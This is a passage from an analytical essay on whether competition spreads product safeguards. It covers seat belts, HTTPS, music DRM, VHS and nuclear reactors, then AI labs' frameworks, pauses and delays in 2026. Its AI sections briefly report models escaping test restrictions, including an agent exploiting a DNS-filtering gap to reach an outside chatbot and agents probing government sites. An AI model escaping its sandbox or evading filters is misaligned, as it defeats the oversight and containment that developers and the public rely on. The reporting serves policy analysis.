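The sales figures don't support that conclusion. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, found that Ford's share of new cars rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5%, but the industry's fell 26.6%. About 11% of Ford buyers ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

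These figures don't prove that safety sold cars either, because Ford also advertised styling and power and dropped the safety theme partway through the model year. Ronan also reports claims that executives at General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's parent company, pressed Ford to stop, but these come largely from the campaigner Ralph Nader, one of the industry's fiercest critics. Still, the campaign did change what competitors sold, in a small and short-lived race to the top. GM had said it didn't plan to offer belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was offering them as an option.

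Seat belts also had a lemons problem, because buyers couldn't judge a belt's strength by looking at it. The number of manufacturers grew from about eight to 125 within roughly a year. When the testing organisation Consumers Union examined 39 brands in 1956, two thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. This is almost certainly too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year, which assumes that people would wear them. After Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966, new cars had to have belts from 1968, but Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, reported that fewer than 20% of occupants used them. If a fifth of people had worn belts and the benefit had been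 proportional, the ten-year delay would have led to about 40,000 deaths.

Airbags need no effort from the driver, and there is better evidence of what buyers would pay for them. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) compared the prices of used cars from the model years just before and after each model got airbags. In 1991, buyers paid between $2,000 and $8,000 more for a driver's airbag, in 2010 dollars. Driver's airbags prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, so a million drivers who each valued theirs at $200 a year would be paying $10 million per life saved. The paper's estimates for the typical buyer were between $7 million and $13 million per life saved.

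But buyers varied enormously in how they valued airbags. Many placed a negative value on them, probably out of distrust, and news in 1996 and 1997 that airbags could endanger young children and short drivers seems to have reduced support. By the early 2000s, the average premium had also turned negative. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that even a safeguard that protects buyers can drive away those who think it might hurt them.

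Researchers disagree about whether customer demand or the law led manufacturers to put airbags in cars. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that manufacturers did so because customers increasingly wanted airbags as news about real crashes spread. The share of consumers who said they would pay $500 extra for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992.

However, a 1984 federal rule had already required every new car to have either a driver's airbag or automatic seat belts by the 1990 model year. Before the rule took effect, airbags were rare outside luxury cars, and Chrysler said that regulation was the main reason it adopted them. A 1991 law then required airbags in all new cars later in the decade, but many manufacturers installed them before the deadline. This was probably because the 1984 rule made them install one of the two devices, and customers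 preferred airbags to automatic belts. The rule also put enough airbags on the road for people to learn from other drivers' experience.

### Why software companies secured their products later

Seat belts have only weak network effects, since a belt works just as well if nobody else has one. Software often has strong ones, and the late computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that this made insecure software profitable. His argument goes roughly as follows:

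1. Network effects, switching costs and the low cost of copying software tend to give one company most of the market.
2. Winning is worth so much that a company should release its product early, even if it has serious flaws.
3. To win, the company also needs other firms to write programs for its system. Strict security makes their work harder, so a new system attracts more programs if it has little security.
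4. Once the company leads the market, it can add security, sometimes in a way that also makes it harder for customers to leave.

Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered this behaviour perfectly rational in such a market, though critics blamed it on the character of Microsoft's managers. Software also had a lemons problem, because buyers couldn't tell which products were secure.

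Another commercial weakness of security work is that customers may hardly notice the improvement, even when the developer has spent heavily on it. Suppose a program has a million flaws and its developer fixes 100,000 of them. If an attacker then discovers one of the original million at random, there is still a 90% chance that the developer missed it.

Microsoft's later history fits the argument well. In January 2002, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Windows had long run on the great majority of desktop computers by then, so Microsoft could delay new features without much risk of losing customers. But Gates may simply have been responding to a series of damaging computer worms in 2001, which had embarrassed Microsoft and worried its business customers.

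Anderson's argument is a strong reason to expect AI developers to release early in markets where customers get locked in. By the same argument, they have a reason to strengthen their safeguards after winning the market, but only against harms that worry their customers, as worms worried Windows users.

### How encryption became normal on the web

Web encryption was neglected at first, in the way Anderson described. HTTPS, which encrypts web pages as they are sent, stops people on the same network from reading or altering what a visitor sees. It has existed since the 1990s, but for years most sites used it only for payments and passwords, if at all.

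Site owners had to do the work of adopting HTTPS, although visitors got most of the benefit. Owners had to buy, install and renew a certificate, a digital document that helps browsers confirm they have reached the right site. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, Aertsen (2016) blames the long delay in adoption on technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives". There was also a modest network effect, because a site that earned money from advertising couldn't fully encrypt its pages until its advertising partners supported encryption too.

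In late 2015, a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that a program could install and renew automatically. Security researcher Scott Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* compares growth before and after, using data from the Firefox browser. The encrypted share of page loads had been rising by about one percentage point every four months, and afterwards it rose by about one point a month.

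Besides free certificates, the digital rights group EFF also credits news about government surveillance, better servers, and pressure from industry, governments and browsers. Google ranked encrypted sites higher in its search results, and browsers began to reserve some features for them. We can't separate these causes, and they probably reinforced each other, because browsers could hardly penalise small sites for lacking encryption while certificates were expensive.

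Around the end of 2016, about half of page loads were encrypted for the first time. The share in Firefox reached 66% by the end of 2017, according to an EFF article quoted in Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* (2017). TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, was encrypted in mid-2026. These sources measure different things, so the exact growth is uncertain.

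The early growth of HTTPS also came from a small number of companies. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues found in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. A few large firms can therefore protect most users before most firms adopt the safeguard. But fraudsters can encrypt their own sites too, so HTTPS does little to protect users from them.

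### Copy protection on music downloads

In the early 2000s, the major record companies sold music downloads with copy protection, often called digital rights management (DRM), which let buyers play songs only on approved devices and copy them only a limited number of times. These restrictions were meant to protect the record companies and musicians from piracy, and they gave customers nothing in return. The same companies sold the same songs on CDs, mostly without copy protection.

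Copy protection had one commercial advantage, mostly for the shops selling the music. A customer with hundreds of protected songs from Apple couldn't easily play them on a rival's music player, so each purchase made switching harder. This helped Apple keep its customers but gave the record companies reason to worry about depending on one shop.

The four major record companies removed copy protection from their catalogues at different times between 2007 and 2009. Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2014) used this staggered removal to compare albums with and without protection. Removing it raised digital sales by 10%. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30%, while sales of the top sellers did not increase.

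One plausible reason for the difference is that people already know the hits but discover obscure music through friends, and an unrestricted file is easier to share. The 10% is a net figure, so it already includes any sales the companies lost because copying became easier. It doesn't include effects on concerts, CDs or musicians outside the major labels.

Of the six cases, the record companies' restriction probably gives the clearest measurement of what a restriction cost the seller. It is also the closest to a model that refuses a legitimate request, because the user gave up something useful to protect other people. The record companies could drop the restriction when it hurt sales, since it mainly protected their own income. A developer that drops a safeguard against weapons may also gain sales, but strangers would bear most of the harm.

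Streaming services such as Spotify later brought back technical limits on copying, and few customers seem to mind. Subscribers can play millions of songs on almost any device, so they rarely have a reason to copy one. Customers may accept even a strict technical restriction if they seldom notice it.

### Did adult films decide the contest between VHS and Betamax?

People sometimes cite video recorders as evidence that a restricted product will always lose. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975, and the Japanese company JVC launched the incompatible VHS in 1976. According to the popular story, Sony kept adult films off Betamax, so customers who wanted them bought VHS and tipped the market in its favor. If this were true, it would be a bad sign for AI models that refuse to write erotica.

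Adult films probably didn't decide the contest between Betamax and VHS. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax fell behind VHS during 1978 and never recovered. At that time, most people bought a recorder to record television, and film rental became a mass business only in the 1980s. Adult films were an important part of the early market for recorded tapes and may have persuaded some people to buy a recorder sooner, but distributors sold them on Betamax as well as VHS, because Sony couldn't control what other companies copied onto Betamax cassettes.

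Recording time is a better explanation for why VHS beat Betamax. The first Betamax cassettes held one hour, which was too short for a film, and the first VHS cassettes held two. JVC also shared its VHS technology widely, so many manufacturers made the machines and competed on price. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, a business school, this openness kept JVC from earning much on its investment. As rental shops spread, they stocked more VHS tapes because VHS machines were more common, which made VHS more attractive still. Sony, which made Betamax, began making VHS recorders in 1988.

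Economists disagree about how strongly even this market tipped toward VHS. In *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) simulated how the American market might have developed under other conditions and found no point after which VHS's lead became irreversible. Betamax might have survived longer with better decisions, although reaching the market first didn't save it.

AI models are also easier to use together than video recorders were. *Winners take some* (2013), a study of competition between standards, argues that several digital standards can coexist when converting between them is cheap. A Betamax recorder couldn't play a VHS tape, but a company can often send the same text to two different models.

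### How a submarine engine became the standard reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and helps keep the reaction going. *Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 1990 paper by the economist Robin Cowan, presents them as an example of lock-in to a technology that may not have been the best. The US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines, where a compact engine mattered more than cheap electricity. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, engineers already had years of experience with light water, and they learned more about the design with each new plant.

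Public money strengthened its lead. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, about 40% of its research money went to power reactors, which implies that they received very roughly 4 to 8% of all federal research money.

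The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after a disaster. The Department of Energy estimates that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as all of the commission's research on civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972. The estimate is highly uncertain because nobody knows exactly how likely a very large accident was. Even so, the government helped a dangerous technology spread by bearing part of the risk, whereas Choi and colleagues want liability to make AI companies more careful.

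Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the international standard. The last one was sold in 1967, according to a history of the industry by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and only a Canadian heavy-water design remained as a potential competitor.

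It is much harder to establish whether this lock-in made nuclear power more dangerous. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that it kept engineers from developing safer reactors, even after severe accidents. This is plausible, but nobody has operated the alternatives on the same scale, so the evidence for their safety is mostly theoretical. Some alternatives also had serious problems. For example, a British military reactor that used graphite caught fire in 1957.

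Engineers could still improve the light-water reactor after the market had locked in to it. According to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, respondents to a later industry survey strongly favoured keeping light water but wanted passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps. Engineers used these ideas in a new generation of light-water plants. When a default product is too costly to replace, adding safeguards to it may be more realistic than hoping that a safer rival will win.

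### What carries over to AI

The six cases are deliberately varied and leave out many forgotten products, so they can't show how often safer products succeed. They are more useful for comparing the conditions under which safeguards spread.

| Case | Who benefited from the safeguard | Cost to the user | Network effects | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway brakes and couplers | Mainly workers | New equipment for the railways | Strong | A common standard, higher productivity and the 1893 law |
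| Seat belts and airbags | Drivers and passengers | Money and some inconvenience | Weak | Federal rules and growing demand |
| Web encryption | Visitors | Almost nothing for visitors, some work for site owners | Modest | Free certificates and pressure from browsers |
| Copy-protected music | Record companies and musicians | Limits on devices and copying | Modest | The companies dropped it, and sales rose |
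| Betamax and VHS | Nobody, since the supposed ban on adult films had little effect | Shorter recordings on early Betamax | Strong | Recording time and widely shared technology |
| Nuclear reactors | People near the plant, if rival designs were safer | Less experience with rival designs | Strong | The Navy's early choice and public money |

Web encryption most resembles safeguards that protect an AI customer's data, especially ones that cloud companies can build in for everybody. Its spread suggests that a safeguard can become normal quickly once it is free, automatic and almost invisible. Filters against misuse are harder to spread this way because they have to pick out the harmful requests, while encryption treats every page alike.

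Seat belts and airbags are more like safeguards that make a model more reliable for a bank or hospital. The buyer benefits but may not know how much, and demand may appear only after a rule, an independent test or a few years of other people's experience. Ford's campaign also suggests that developers should be careful about drawing conclusions from one year of poor sales.

Railway brakes and couplers resemble AI safeguards that protect other people and work best when every company has them, such as tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The railways' problem was easier in one respect, because a freight car had to connect to other companies' cars, and those companies could refuse one with the wrong coupler. An open-weight model doesn't have to connect to other companies' systems, so they have no similar way to refuse one that lacks safeguards.

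Copy protection resembles over-refusal by AI models. The early choice of light-water reactors is more like a government adopting one AI model before the market has settled. If the Pentagon helped a less constrained model become the standard for its contractors, the tools and experience built up around that model could also attract later buyers. But this effect would probably be weaker than it was for reactors, because AI developers already have many private customers.

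These comparisons are all limited because AI products are replaced much faster. Freight cars lasted for decades and reactors can run for more than 40 years, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice within about five months. A bad default may therefore be easier to replace than a bad reactor design, but a good safeguard can also disappear with the next version. If lawmakers took seven years to enforce a rule, as they did with railway brakes, the products it was written for would no longer be in use.

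Altered AI models are also far easier to copy than altered cars. Someone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model can share the new version with anyone, whereas a driver who cut out a seat belt changed only one car. Copy-protected music is the closest earlier case, because one person could remove the protection from a song and share it with millions. An altered model could do more harm, though, because it may help people commit serious crimes, while a pirated song mostly cost its owner money.

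Victims of AI misuse may also find it harder to get protection than brakemen did. Brakemen had unions, their employers knew who had been hurt, and from 1889 the federal government published the number of deaths, all of which made the danger difficult for Congress to ignore. People harmed by AI-written fraud or fake photographs are scattered and often can't trace the harm to a company.

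## What AI companies have done when safeguards became costly

AI developers have faced choices much like those of the railways and carmakers. By December 2026, they had published safety policies and later weakened parts of them, and two of the leading companies had paused or postponed work on new models. Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports his view that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. His critics doubt that rivals will copy the safeguards that matter most.

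### The race to the top

Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described three ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. They may have to match its responsible practices to attract the best staff. And the public can oversee the whole industry better when Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of AI's risks.

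Competition for staff is the most interesting of these because it doesn't depend on customers. Suppose a researcher turns down two other companies for Anthropic because it lets outsiders inspect its safety work. Amodei asks such recruits to tell the other companies why they were turned down. He writes that after a few of these conversations, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. A safeguard that protects people other than the buyer could spread this way even if no buyer would pay for it, because good researchers are scarce and some of them care about those people.

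Amodei refers to the practice in this account only as "X", so outsiders can't check how often it has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though that might help safeguards spread.

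Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic has to lead the industry to have the most influence on its rivals' safety practices, and its lead pushes them to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. Amodei admits this tension. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own safeguards badly inadequate for the most powerful future models, so he thinks that even if every rival copied them, the safety benefits wouldn't justify the push towards more powerful models. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works to some extent if Anthropic is in second place.

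Critics also argue that competition rewards only the safety that customers notice. Users soon noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o, but hardly any would have noticed if OpenAI had spent less time testing whether its models help people make biological weapons. If the critics are right, we should expect rivals to copy safeguards that are cheap or visible to customers, and to drop the others when they become expensive. If Amodei is right, we should expect rivals to also copy some expensive safeguards that customers don't notice, even if no government requires it.

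### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safeguards is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its most advanced models and holding back dangerous ones. Anthropic published its framework first. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical survey, finds the same four parts in all the main frameworks: a list of dangerous abilities, tests for them, the safeguards required at each level of ability, and a promise not to release a model if its safeguards fall short.

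| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Nearest international AI summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, February 2025 |

The order fits Amodei's account, but government requests for these frameworks could also explain the dates. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and Meta published its framework about a week before that deadline. *The AI Downside* attributes the similarities between frameworks partly to this international process and partly to safety researchers who moved between companies.

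Competition may explain OpenAI's framework, which came after three months, better than Meta's, which came after 17. Comparing companies that signed at Seoul with similar ones that didn't would help separate the causes, as would internal records of why each company decided to write a framework. Either way, the race was slow, since 17 months is longer than many AI models stay on the market.

Publishing a framework is also easier than adding safeguards, so it matters more whether companies act on their frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Bengio and colleagues reported that several other developers added safeguards that year for similar reasons. Those developers may have been copying Anthropic, or their models may have reached the same abilities.

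AI companies still differ widely on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI developers on safety, gave no company more than a C+ in 2025. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic scored highest with a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI failed (Cross, 2026, *CIOs Face Unpredictable AI Access as Zuckerberg Breaks From Amodei-Altman Alignment*). These grades are partly a matter of opinion, but a gap this wide is hard to explain if competition reliably makes the weakest companies improve.

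### What Meta would and wouldn't copy

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as employees so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called this a "great idea" and pledged to do the same, Cross reports. On September 16, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called for independent evaluators, but he didn't support Amodei's proposal to slow down.

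Altman's quick reply is good evidence for the race to the top, though it was only a promise. Evaluators take up staff time and may learn company secrets, but they needn't delay a product. Slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice, and Meta has a particular reason to avoid it, because its models trail those of the leading developers and it would have a harder time catching up if everybody slowed down together.

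Competition could therefore plausibly explain Meta's position, but Zuckerberg may also sincerely think the danger is smaller than Amodei believes. If Meta took the lead and Zuckerberg then started to favour a slowdown, competitive interest would look like the better explanation.

The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. But Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the proposal, and the products of Musk's xAI were hardly in the lead. If more companies accept evaluators, it will be harder to credit Anthropic for it, because a White House accord has since encouraged the whole industry to take similar steps.

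### The promises that companies loosened

A promise to hold back a dangerous model doesn't constrain a company until it has built one. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself an exception, saying it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

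This clause is almost by definition a response to competition, since a competitor's release triggers it. It can also be reasonably defended with the argument Anthropic uses when it loosens filters on abilities that rival models already have. The clause might discourage careless releases, because a rival would know that its advantage might not last, much as a shop's promise to match any price can discourage competitors from starting a price war.

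But OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions are met, and here too the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. It would help to know what OpenAI's safety staff advised when the company drafted the clause, and whether a particular rival prompted it.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its original promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if its competitors did not stop. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic promised to delay its work only if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

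Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests couldn't yet show clearly when a model had become too dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from the rest of the industry.

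Competition is again the best explanation for Anthropic's new policy. The policy appeared in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but it did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demands, so that pressure probably wasn't the reason. Regulation mattered mainly because no law bound every developer. Such a law would have made a promise to stop much less risky for Anthropic.

This revision is probably the strongest evidence against the race to the top, because Anthropic, the company most committed to the idea, cited its rivals as a reason to promise less. In its defence, a promise it couldn't keep would have protected nobody, and openly weakening a policy at least lets outsiders object. If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to restore the promise once its main rivals accept the same one.

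In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signers know their employers better than outside economists do, but they may worry more about the race than their colleagues do.

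### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after a model escaped its restrictions. The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to the first pause. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its training and moved resources to safety work.

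OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework because its new model, Astra, was close to a level of hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical". The new monitoring used about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, which required stronger safeguards under the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

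OpenAI accepted a substantial cost to monitor its unreleased models, even though ordinary ChatGPT users can't see whether it does so. This doesn't fit the view that companies pay only for safety that customers notice. But the company also had selfish reasons, because a model that breaks into another company may expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and the July escape had compromised parts of its own research systems.

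The second incident was less serious. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an agent in a test environment found a gap in DNS filtering and used it on September 20 to reach an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

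According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It did not announce the pause until September 25. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

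If training stopped on September 20, OpenAI was reacting to the escape before the public knew about it. If it stopped on September 25, bad publicity and pressure from lawmakers look like more important reasons. OpenAI's computer logs record when each training run stopped, so they could settle which date is correct.

An incident is still the best explanation for both pauses. Regulation was a real but uncertain threat. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that week that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes". OpenAI itself argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing this kind of training.

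Competition was a reason not to pause. OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants every developer to show that its safeguards work before its models pass agreed levels of ability. The two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total. This suggests that a frightening incident can outweigh competition for a few weeks, but it is little evidence that one could do so for six months.

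### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said in November that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. Amodei wrote that the company needed at least six more weeks to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliably safe. He added that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it better evidence of voluntary restraint than a delay that followed an incident. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

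The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In June, by contrast, it had released Fable with very broad filters instead of waiting for more precise ones.

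Incidents probably influenced the delay more than Amodei's denial suggests. In September he had named OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons to slow down, and had urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic had also found three cases in which its own models escaped from test environments. The delay was voluntary in that no new accident forced it, but it followed alarming incidents that summer.

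Some readers doubted that the pause was a real delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could check whether the delay was real by comparing the original training schedule with how Anthropic used its computers between November and January.

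Even a real delay of six weeks may change very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

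The forecasters expect another of Anthropic's decisions to have a larger effect. After training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept to this rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

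Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent support. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may drop it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

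These forecasts don't measure how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead by about half. But OpenAI had already lost time to its own pauses, which made waiting less risky for Anthropic. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its stock market listing raised $81 billion, when it could easily afford to wait.

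Expected regulation may have contributed too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that calls for new AI restrictions were growing in Washington and that control of Congress was about to change. In his essay, Amodei presented the company's measures as first steps towards the law he was proposing. A company that already follows a rule has less to lose when the rule becomes law, and its example may persuade lawmakers that the rule is practical.

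Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than any single factor explains Anthropic's delay. Concern about faster AI research, a strong market position and the prospect of a new law all favored a delay. Anthropic's motive would be clearer if it extended the delay after a rival had overtaken it and while Congress showed no interest in acting.

### Whether customers left

There is no public sign that customers left either company because of these decisions, and so far they have had little reason to. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran normally throughout the September pause, and Anthropic kept all its current models on sale. A training pause doesn't affect customers until a competitor releases something better. Anthropic will probably face that risk in 2027, when its next model arrives later than planned. The hold on new releases could drive customers away sooner, especially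 if it lasts for months.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but had recovered to about $92 by the previous close, so part of the rise may have been a continuing rebound. Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter. We can't tell from one day's share price whether these explanations are right or investors preferred caution.

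Cross reports that an analyst at the research firm Gartner told companies that use AI to expect uneven access to advanced models, because developers now disagree about what to release and when. He recommended that they keep their own software separate from the model so that they can change suppliers easily. If many companies follow this advice, the next developer that holds back a model will be less protected by switching costs than Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2026.

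## Laws and purchasing rules that change what safeguards cost

Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they rarely try to win by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most plausible reason is that a drug company bears more of the cost when its product hurts people. Regulation, lawsuits, customers and the industry's own rules have together raised the minimum level of safety a company needs to do business.

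Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, and in 2019 hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. Drug companies, by contrast, can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so skipping the tests wouldn't get them to market any sooner.

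The release race described earlier gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be. In the main example, a company that releases an untested model gains about $70 million if its rival tests first and about $120 million if its rival also releases an untested model. If offenders were certain to be caught, a penalty of more than $120 million would make testing the better choice in both cases. If regulators caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $480 million.

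### Minimum standards, and how weak ones can backfire

A minimum standard protects a careful company from rivals that would otherwise undercut it. If every developer has to spend $2 per customer on a safeguard, none of them loses customers to a rival that skips it, even if the safeguard benefits only people who aren't customers.

Deciding what the standard should require is much harder. Askell and colleagues warned that regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lax. The EU has struggled even to write its technical standards. In 2023 it asked two standards bodies for standards on high-risk uses of AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, reports that the two bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The European Commission, which enforces the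 rules, hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

A safety standard that is too low can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a health care company, that adapts it and sells the result. The developer first decides how much safety to add, then the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

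A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Each point of safety brings in $2, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds $x$ points pays $x^2/20$ dollars, so each further point costs more than the last. Without rules, each company adds 10 points, because an eleventh would cost more than the $1 it gets back.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
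|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 16 for the finished product | 0 | 16 | 16 | $16.00 | $3.20 |
| 12 for the developer's model | 12 | 10 | 22 | $14.80 | $17.00 |
| 20 for the model and 40 for the product | 20 | 20 | 40 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

With a 16-point minimum for the finished product, the developer can add nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the specialist must supply all 16 points. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak minimums can reduce safety in this way in a broad class of cases. This happens only if the minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it, and never if the rule covers the developer alone.

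A strong rule that applies to both companies can make the product safer and increase their profits. Each company would add more safety if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the last rule in the table guarantees that.

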